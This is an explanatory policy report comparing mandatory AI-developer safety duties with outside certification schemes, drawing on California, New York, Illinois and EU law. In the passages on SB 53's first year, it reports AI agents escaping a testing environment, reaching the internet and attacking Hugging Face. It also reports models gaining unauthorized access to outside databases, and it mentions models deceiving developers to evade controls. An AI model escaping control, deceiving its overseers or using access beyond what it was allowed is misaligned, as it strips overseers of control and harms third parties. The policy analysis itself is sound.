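# Mandatory Safety Duties and Outside Certification Thresholds for AI Developers

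## Two ways to oversee AI developers and the tasks they divide

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers call these companies frontier developers and usually identify them by the computing power or money spent on training a model, or by the company's revenue. The harms that worry lawmakers most are rare and very large, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack on a power grid. Governments have two broad ways of making developers guard against these harms.

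One way to oversee AI developers is to write safety duties into law. Every developer the law covers must meet these mandatory minimum duties or face a penalty. The other way is to let an outside party, which is neither the developer nor the government, judge whether a developer or its model is safe enough and certify those that are. The level of safety required for certification is the certification threshold. Many American bills borrow from both designs, so it helps to look at each separately first.

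### One model under each design

Take an invented company, Larkfield, which has finished training a model called Lark-3 and wants to release it next month.

Under mandatory minimum duties, the legislature sets rules for every developer of Larkfield's size, and neither Larkfield nor its competitors can opt out. Larkfield must test Lark-3 for certain dangerous abilities and hold the model back if it poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. Larkfield's own staff run the tests and decide whether the company has met its duties. The company receives no certificate that Lark-3 is safe, and in the usual version nobody outside the company has to approve the release. The state enforces the duties afterwards. If officials learn that Larkfield skipped half the tests, the state can sue, and a court can fine the company or order it to withdraw the model.

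Under a certification threshold, the legislature names an outcome, such as models giving no real help to people trying to make biological weapons. A government agency then licenses several private bodies to judge whether a model achieves that outcome, and each body publishes its own threshold. Larkfield picks a body, pays its fee and lets its testers examine Lark-3. If the model passes, Larkfield gets a certificate for that version, which it can show to customers, insurers and perhaps a court. If the model fails, Larkfield can fix it and try again, or release it uncertified, since certification is voluntary in the pure form of this design.

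If a legislature bans uncertified releases, the certificate becomes a licence and the system becomes a hybrid. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for something close to this in a June 2026 essay, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes in *SB 813* (2026), its analysis of a California bill. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power, and regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration would block or reverse the release of unsafe models.

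### Eight tasks

Either kind of oversight breaks down into the same eight tasks. The table gives the normal holder of each.

| Task | Question to settle | Mandatory minimum duty | Certification threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Which harms must developers prevent? | Legislature | Legislature |
| Setting the threshold | How safe is safe enough? | Legislature or agency, with courts interpreting words such as "reasonable" | Outside party |
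| Licensing the assessor | Who is fit to judge? | Nobody, since there is no private assessor | Government agency |
| Choosing the assessor | Who judges this developer? | Agency, which assigns its own staff | Developer, from among the licensed bodies |
| Paying | Who bears the cost of the assessment? | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | Developer, through a fee |
| Assessing | Does this developer or model measure up? | Developer first, then officials | Outside party |
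| Enforcing | What happens to a developer that falls short? | Agency or attorney general seeks a penalty | Outside party refuses or withdraws the certificate; agency can withdraw the outside party's own licence |
| Compensating victims | Who pays the people a model harms? | Developer, if a court finds it liable | Developer, if a court finds it liable, though the certificate may help its defence |

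Under both designs, government sets the goal. Under certification, private parties set the threshold, choose and pay the assessors, and carry out the assessments. Setting the threshold is probably the largest of these transfers of responsibility. Almost everyone can agree that a model should not help build a biological weapon, but people disagree about how much help, to how skilled a person, is too much.

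Assessors have to please whoever chooses and pays them, and developers already do a good deal of both. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists complained that safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on assessors that companies select.

Enforcing and compensating are easy to confuse because both can end with a developer paying money, but the money goes to different people. Illinois passed a frontier AI law in 2026 that only the state's attorney general can enforce. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that it expressly rules out a private right of action, which would let individuals sue under the statute. If Lark-3 harmed a family in Illinois, the state could collect a penalty from Larkfield, but the family would still have to bring its own case under ordinary injury law to seek compensation.

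### Audits, assessments and certificates

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using one word, usually "audit", for different kinds of checks. Suppose Larkfield has published a frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer states how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. In it, Larkfield promises two weeks of biological-weapons testing before any release.

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what a law or its own published policy requires. The auditor reads Larkfield's test logs, sees that testing stopped sooner than required, after nine days, and reports a breach. The auditor does not judge whether nine days would have been enough in practice.

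In an adequacy assessment, the assessor judges whether the safeguards are good enough, regardless of who wrote them. The assessor might find that Larkfield tested for the full two weeks but never tried the methods a skilled attacker would use, so the clean result is weak evidence that the safeguards work. Larkfield would then pass the compliance audit but fail the adequacy assessment.

A certificate records that a developer or a model met a threshold. For example, it might record that the 1 March version of Lark-3 met a named certifier's threshold for biological misuse. A certificate can be based on either kind of check, and a reader who does not know which kind was used learns very little from it.

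Adequacy is much harder to judge than compliance. A compliance auditor can do much of the job with records and interviews, while an adequacy assessor has to judge what malicious people could do with the model. The tests for this are still poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), calls it "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

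Several American laws and bills give this work to an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems or developers. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that an IVO's finding should cover only one version of a system and only the uses and conditions on record, so that an updated model needs a new review. Statutory definitions can be looser. The California law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) defines an IVO as an auditor that a state agency has designated for its demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks, and does not provide for a certificate.

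### What "mandatory" leaves open

A safety duty can be mandatory without the government writing its content, although people often assume otherwise. California's 2025 frontier law, SB 53, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection written while the bill was before the legislature. Under a law of that kind, Larkfield is in breach if it promises two weeks of testing and does nine days, but not if it promises three days and does three. A legislature could also order every developer to meet a standard that an industry association publishes, and that duty would be just as binding. In both cases developers must comply, but how much safety they must deliver depends on what the framework or standard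 requires.

An audit can likewise be mandatory without leading to a certificate or requiring the model to reach a set level of safety. In Illinois, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year beginning in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and describes any material deviations. The lead auditor signs to certify the results of the audit, but does not certify that the model is safe.

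The opposite arrangement exists too. California now has a procedure for designating IVOs, and no developer has to hire one.

### From SB 1047 to outside verification

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, shaped the current American debate. Its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would at first have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and costly modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely, and a written safety protocol. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical or biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. If a violation caused harm or posed an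 imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation.

SB 1047 would mostly have imposed a mandatory minimum duty on developers, but it would also have given a role to private auditors. From 2026, each developer would have had to retain an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. The drafters tried to make this manageable by requiring each developer to write its protocol objectively enough for a third party to tell readily whether the developer had followed it. But the audit would also have had to cover the bill's broader requirements, including reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place. It is hard to see how an auditor could report on compliance with such an open-ended duty without also assessing whether the safeguards were adequate.

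Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe and that developers needed safety protocols. But he objected that the bill lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and capabilities, and said regulation has to keep pace with the technology. He then convened an expert working group, which reported in June 2025, and California enacted SB 53, a narrower law based on transparency, later that year. SB 53 requires developers to disclose the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the role, "if any", of third-party evaluators (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). New York also enacted a frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, which, like SB 53, does not require audits.

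In July 2025 an Assembly committee amended SB 53 to require yearly third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left the requirement out. Several other California AI bills lost their audit clauses in the same period. Trade associations opposing one auditing bill described the existing supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent". From that objection, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, against what standards and with what accountability. If that diagnosis is right, a legislature needs to address the licensing of auditors before it can sensibly require audits.

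Several states have since taken up this approach. In 2025, an early version of California's SB 813 proposed private certifiers (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), and the bill became law in September 2026 as the IVO procedure. Kalkar and colleagues report that Ohio legislators proposed a voluntary IVO licence in December 2025, Virginia commissioned a study of the idea in April 2026, and Connecticut approved a pilot with up to five IVOs in May. In July, Illinois mandated independent audits of frontier developers without first trying a voluntary scheme. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state to require them.

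Federal proposals go further. Under the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of June 2026, licensed IVOs would perform both kinds of check on large frontier developers, verifying compliance and judging whether the framework is adequate. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the House introduced on July 23, combines independent audits with ongoing assessments and bases duties on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Both were still proposals in October.

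Meanwhile, the White House has taken a voluntary approach. In early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The agreement is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). If the companies keep to it, they will have auditors a year before Illinois starts requiring them.

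## What makes a safety duty a mandatory minimum

A mandatory minimum duty differs from a voluntary promise in three ways, each of which can serve as a test. It binds every developer the law covers, whether or not the developer agreed to it. Someone other than the developer sets its content, and a developer that breaches it faces a penalty. The White House agreement is a voluntary promise, so any of its six companies could break its commitment to hire an auditor without breaking the law.

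The test about content causes the most difficulty. Suppose a law ordered Larkfield, the invented developer, to take whatever precautions it considered suitable. Larkfield could comply by deciding that none were suitable, so the law would require nothing. A law can avoid this problem without specifying a number or a particular experiment. "Take reasonable care" is vague, but a judge decides what it means and can rule against Larkfield.

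### Four kinds of duty

Frontier AI laws and bills can use four kinds of duty, which guarantee very different amounts of safety. Suppose Larkfield's tests show that Lark-3 gives real help to someone trying to grow a dangerous virus.

Under a duty to disclose, Larkfield has to publish that finding. Once it has done so, it may release the model.

Under a duty to follow its own framework, whether Larkfield must hold back Lark-3 depends on what it wrote there. If it promised to hold back any model with this ability, it must hold back Lark-3. If it promised only that managers would weigh the risks against the benefits, they can do that and still release the model.

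Under a duty of reasonable care, Larkfield has to do what a sensible developer would do with such a result. SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk was a duty of this kind. The standard gets stricter as the field learns more, without new legislation. But Larkfield may learn only in court what the duty required.

The law can impose a duty to keep risk below a stated level, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year that the model contributes to a mass-casualty attack. Larkfield breaches that duty if the risk exceeds that level, however careful it has been.

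None of the laws compared below sets a maximum level of risk. The American laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. These figures set how large a harm must be before a developer has to plan for it, but the laws don't limit how likely that harm may be.

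### The statutes compared

The terms in the table come from the laws themselves: *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's unofficial copy of the enacted text; the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in 2026; the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, usually called SB 315; and the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024.

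| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; the heaviest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days; make no misleading safety claims | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
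| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement and pay a levy | Attorney general; a state office for filing failures | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for filing failures | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Attorney general; the emergency management agency for filing failures | Same as New York | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
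| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Keep technical documentation; inform companies that build on the model; adopt a copyright policy; publish a summary of training content | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations | Evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | European Commission | Same as Article 53 | Same as Article 53 |

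The compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would presumptively be subject to the European systemic-risk duties but not to any of the three state laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules, warns that seemingly small disagreements over scope and definitions have historically been serious obstacles to legislation.

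California's framework duty applies to "large" frontier developers, meaning those above the revenue line. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the risks of using its models inside the company. With each new model, the developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developer chooses that other schedule itself in California, while in New York the state office has to agree to it.

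DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that SB 53 would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. That description fits, since most of the law's fixed requirements concern disclosure.

The laws bind smaller frontier developers less firmly than large ones. A company below the revenue threshold still has to publish a basic report with each model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the main penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with billions in investment and almost no sales could train a model as capable as Lark-3, conceal a critical incident, and face no fine under that clause. A state might still act against it under another statute. California's unfair competition law, for example, allows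 claims based on breaches of other laws. Under the frontier laws alone, though, the duties on smaller developers lack a penalty and so are not mandatory minimums.

The penalties are small even for large developers. A company must have more than $500 million in revenue to count as large, so California's cap for each violation is less than 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation, and a court might find several in one lapse. In the European Union, a company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. SB 1047 would have allowed fines of more than $10 million for a first violation, even for the cheapest model it originally covered. New York moved in the same direction as California while negotiating its law. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version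 lowered the fines in the original proposal and dropped third-party audits.

New York, unlike California, bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file that names the company's owners and contacts. Developers file the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and share the office's running costs. This requirement is closer to a business registration than to a safety licence, because the office does not have to judge the model before accepting the statement. The office can also write rules to implement the Act, and the legislature expressly invited it to consider further reporting and publication requirements.

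Article 55 of the EU AI Act comes closer to setting a minimum for safety itself. Providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, defined broadly enough to include serious harm to public health, public security and fundamental rights. The provider does not have the final say on whether its safeguards are sufficient, because the Commission can evaluate the model, request further mitigation or the model's withdrawal from the market, and fine a provider that refuses. The Act does not specify how low the risk must be, and providers can rely on an approved Code of Practice to show compliance until harmonised standards exist. Still, a European provider that fully followed its own safety plan could be in breach because the plan was weak, whereas a Californian provider could not be in breach for that reason alone. Article 53 is much more like the state laws because it mostly concerns documents.

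### The Illinois audit

Illinois kept the California model, in which developers write their own frameworks, and added an auditor to check them. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Levi and colleagues. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) gives January 1, 2028 as the starting date for the whole law, but large developers need a disclosure statement on file from January 1, 2027. The framework and audit duties begin on January 1, 2028, and a company that first qualifies as large after that date has 90 days to hire an auditor.

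The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but not on terms that depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

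The audit report must contain seven things:

- whether the developer has substantially complied
- any material deviations, with an explanation and recommendations
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority
- the names of the people who worked on the audit
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts its staff have
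- the method of the audit and the kinds of information reviewed
- the lead auditor's signature certifying the results

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. If those officials ask to see the report itself, they again get a redacted version under the Act. So the private auditor may see more of the evidence than the officials who decide whether to sue.

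In the terms used earlier, Illinois requires a compliance audit, and its depth depends on how much the developer promised in its framework. The statute calls for an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section", and none of the seven items requires the auditor to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Cooley argues that AI audits go beyond ordinary compliance work because they involve verifying that safeguards are effective in practice, but the statute supports a narrower reading. An auditor would have to examine effectiveness if the developer promised a particular result, such as blocking 99 percent of attempts to obtain weapons instructions. If the developer promised only to apply "appropriate" safeguards, the auditor could do little more than confirm that it had applied some.

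A developer that fails to hire an auditor breaches the Act, which can cost it $1 million. A bad report is not in itself a breach, although the failures it describes may be. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the first report. The duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day, so the first auditors will have only a short record under Illinois law to examine.

### When the developer writes its own framework

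In all three states, most of what the law provides on safety, as opposed to disclosure, is in a document that the developer writes. Suppose Larkfield's document covers each of the ten subjects in a sentence or two. It promises that staff Larkfield chooses will spend three days testing for biological misuse, and that managers will then take the results into account. Larkfield does this and releases Lark-3. Did the law hold it to any minimum?

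There is a good case that it did. Larkfield could not have gone without a framework or left out one of the subjects, because the state can fine a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document. It also could not have quietly cut the three days to one, or made a materially misleading statement about the model's catastrophic risks unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Larkfield cannot change that last duty through anything it writes in its framework. Without such a law, a company could abandon its framework with no such penalty. The California legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

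Publication also lets outsiders compare companies' promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria to establish what each framework commits its company to. Such comparisons can embarrass companies with thin frameworks and show legislatures where to tighten the law.

The argument against counting the framework duty as a mandatory minimum is that Larkfield chose the three days and could have chosen one. The state cannot punish it for choosing a weak promise, so the duty fails the test about content. The penalty even gives Larkfield a reason to promise less. A cautious lawyer would recommend promising "appropriate" testing rather than two weeks of testing, because the vaguer promise is harder to break and harder for an auditor to check.

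Under SB 53, a developer can also rewrite its framework when a promise becomes expensive, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that responsible scaling policies, an early form of these frameworks, "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* repeats the prediction and their reasoning that the investors and computing suppliers who fund billion-dollar training runs will not tolerate commitments that cut into returns. The state laws make a retreat more awkward by requiring the company to explain it publicly, but they do not prevent it.

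The critics have the stronger argument about the level of safety. The state laws set a real minimum for planning, honesty and keeping commitments, but a developer can meet it and still release a model that a competent assessor would consider unsafe. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, so Larkfield's one-sentence entries might fail there while passing in California. But a detailed description of a weak safeguard would still comply with New York's law.

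In its blueprint for federal rules, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes keeping the published frameworks but holding each one to minimum federal standards that define what is adequate. Larkfield would still write its own plan, but three days of testing would be lawful only if the standard allowed it.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53's supporters defended it partly as a way to gather evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group Governor Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047, called the approach "trust but verify". Under this approach, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government checks their claims.

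In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026). They write that risks which were hypothetical before the law passed have since become documented concerns, as models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. They call SB 53 a critical first step that has already inspired the New York and Illinois laws, but consider some basic questions undecided, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. They also think California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Since finishing the guide, one contributor has joined the state office that receives SB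 53 reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

The worry about incident reports comes from an attack in July 2026. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. The attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state's position was that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's frontier safety law, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

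SB 53's definitions help explain this result. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury, one from tampering with or theft of model weights and the other from loss of control of a model. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and the definition of catastrophic risk uses the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An attack that injures nobody and does moderate damage can fall outside all four. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, amendments narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm. SB 1047 would have applied earlier, to certain incidents that demonstrably raised the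 risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request.

New York and Illinois copied California's four categories of critical incident almost word for word. Their 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but an attack that California does not count as a critical incident would probably not trigger it.

The framework duty has also led to a dispute. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so for its latest models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI broke its own published commitment, which is the kind of breach SB 53 can punish.

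The episode also bears out an earlier criticism in ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. An outside group is much more likely to notice that a document is missing than that a company ran a test badly.

California's main legal action so far followed the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and then served a subpoena on OpenAI (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco on November 16 (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The complaint, which a court has yet to decide, alleges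 that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models during experiments, and that for weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the testing environment.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition law and a nuisance provision of its civil code, but not SB 53. Both laws apply to businesses of every kind. Under them, the state can seek an injunction, an order to remove the danger, and civil penalties, while SB 53's own enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties. Under nuisance law, a court also decides what conduct is unacceptable, whatever the company's framework promised. For this attack, then, the duty whose content OpenAI could not choose came mainly from law that California had before it regulated frontier AI.

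It is too early to judge much else about SB 53's record. The Office of Emergency Services is not due to publish its first summary of incident reports until January 1, 2027. Europe has an even shorter record of enforcement, since the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026.

### Whether binding standards are premature

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly for lack of evidence, and critics of later proposals have made that objection more specific. In comments on a proposed framework called *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that there are no agreed methods for evaluating several of the main dangers, including loss of control, AI systems that improve themselves, and even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. The proposal would leave a federal testing center, CAISI, to develop the methods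 later with the companies whose models it would evaluate. The Institute also objected that much of the proposal relies on the term "severe risk" without defining it. It compared this to a 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents, which after four years still has no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Suppose a legislature banned the release of any model that scored above 60 percent on a named virology exam. If the exam mostly measured textbook knowledge, the ban would block some harmless models and allow some dangerous ones. Developers would learn to train models to score just under 60 percent. Replacing the exam might take the legislature a year or more, during which companies would spend their safety budgets on a test that researchers no longer trusted. With problems like these in mind, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should begin by requiring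 transparency, because detailed rules cannot keep up with AI. Singer and colleagues also see a danger in locking in policies that do not work, but they weigh it against the danger that waiting leaves society exposed.

Many useful duties do not depend on a mature science of evaluation. A law can require developers to secure model weights, monitor experimental agents and keep those agents off the public internet. OpenAI's alleged failures before the Hugging Face attack mostly involved duties of this kind. An inspector could check whether anyone was reading the logs without a settled way to measure a model's ability to design a pathogen. A duty of reasonable care also depends less on that science, because a court can ask whether the developer used the best tests available at the time. However, developers would have to plan around a standard that judges with little technical training might apply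 years later.

Anyone who wants to wait for evidence also needs a law that requires collecting it. SB 53's definition of a critical incident is fairly precise, so it avoids the vagueness the Institute complained about, but it excluded the year's best-known AI attack from the reporting duty. A legislature could easily fix that by requiring a report whenever a model enters outside systems without permission, whatever the damage.

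The objection is much stronger against a ceiling on risk, because a regulator cannot enforce a one-in-a-million limit when no one can measure the risk to within a factor of a hundred. It also applies in part to ARI's proposal for federal standards of adequacy, depending on what they cover. Standards for securing model weights could draw on existing security practice, but a limit on how much a model may help with biological weapons would need tests that evaluators do not yet agree on.

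## Certification thresholds and who sets them

Certification lets an outside party, rather than a legislature, choose the test and the passing result, but it still requires good tests. A certification threshold has four parts: the property measured, the level required, the version and use covered, and how long the certificate lasts. A customer needs to know all four to understand what a certificate means.

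Suppose a certifier called Northgate, also invented, offers a certificate for biological misuse. The property is how much a model helps people with a biology degree plan the growth of a dangerous virus. To measure it, Northgate gives Lark-3 to half the volunteers and only a search engine to the other half, and virologists score everyone's plans out of 100. The level is a gap of less than 10 points between the two groups' average scores. The certificate covers the 1 March version of Lark-3, used in Larkfield's own app with its safety filter on, and lasts twelve months.

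The volunteers using Lark-3 average 52 and the others average 46, so the model passes. In April, Larkfield trains it further on laboratory records to help drug companies work out why their experiments fail, and releases the result as Lark-3.1. The same skill would also help someone work out why their virus will not grow. If Northgate repeated its test, the gap might be 6 points again or 20, and nobody can tell which from the March result. The certificate remains valid for another eleven months, but it covers a version that most customers no longer use.

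A new use of a model can matter as much as a new version. OpenAI's guidance on outside evaluations emphasizes that a model's abilities depend on the tools, memory and budget it is given, according to the nonprofit Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Northgate's certificate therefore doesn't cover a customer who connects the 1 March version to laboratory software and lets it work for hours, even though the model is the same. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* reports that panelists at a February 2026 workshop said evaluators typically try a handful of prompts, while some failures emerge only in conversations of hundreds of turns.

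Kalkar and colleagues propose a separate review for every new version, which would give certifiers a lot of work. The policy researcher Dean Ball observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that developers update their models almost weekly. He would rather regulate the company, including all its models, internal processes and research practices. A company certificate would stay current for longer, but it could show that Larkfield has a careful procedure for checking updates without showing that Lark-3.1 is safe.

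### Two private thresholds already in use

Companies can already seek certification against two private standards for AI, which differ in this way. ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023, covers a company's management system for AI. According to *Regulatory Markets* (2026), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, it requires a company to adopt a policy on responsible AI, set objectives such as fairness and explainability, assess the impact of its systems, employ competent staff and keep records. But the company chooses its own objectives and decides all the technical detail.

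Larkfield could earn this certificate without Lark-3 having to reach a set score on any test of biological misuse. In that respect the standard resembles the framework duties in California, New York and Illinois, where the developer also writes most of the content. *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026) reports a surge of interest in the standard over the previous year, though Manimbo and Sigman's firm, Schellman, sells the certification.

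The AIUC-1 standard comes closer to measuring what an AI system does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Each certificate covers a particular deployment of an agent, which is an AI system that takes actions such as sending emails or running code. AIUC attacks the agent in test scenarios to see whether it leaks data, invents facts, follows malicious instructions hidden in its input, or uses tools without permission. An outside auditor examines the company's policies and records. Schellman, the first firm authorized to carry out these audits, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks. The certificate lasts twelve months, with new technical tests at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. AIUC also revises the standard every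 quarter.

Customers still need to read what a certificate covers and how each requirement was met. The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and on harm to society, and the latter include safeguards against cyberattacks and threats to national security. The certificate may therefore rest partly on paperwork for catastrophic risks, even if protection against data leaks was tested with real attacks.

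### Three proposals

No public authority decides what outcome ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 must achieve. Three proposals would give government some part in that decision.

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a preprint by Clark and Hadfield from December 2019, when Clark worked at OpenAI, describes a regulatory market for AI. Government sets outcomes, either as numbers, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as principles, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. It then licenses several private regulators, each of which must show that its methods achieve those outcomes. Every company in the field must buy the services of one of these regulators, but it can choose which one and switch to another. The private regulator writes requirements, monitors the company and can fine it. Government monitors the results, for instance by comparing the accident rates of each regulator's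 customers, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose customers do badly.

Under this plan, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency but not on quality, which should stay constant because a regulator that fails to secure the required outcomes loses its licence. Hadfield and Clark designed the arrangement because governments struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements quickly. Industry standards bodies have more technical knowledge, but nobody elected them to decide, say, how much unfairness a hiring system may show in exchange for efficiency.

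Ball, who wrote his proposal as a fellow at Fathom, names *Regulatory Markets* among its largest inspirations but makes participation voluntary. A government commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal credibility and are independent of industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer that opts in undergoes an annual audit and, if it meets the standards, gains a safe harbor from lawsuits over injury or damage that other people cause by misusing its models. It loses this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, or if the private body finds that it has not complied. The commission periodically audits and relicenses the private bodies. If it revokes a body's license, every developer that body certified loses its safe harbor.

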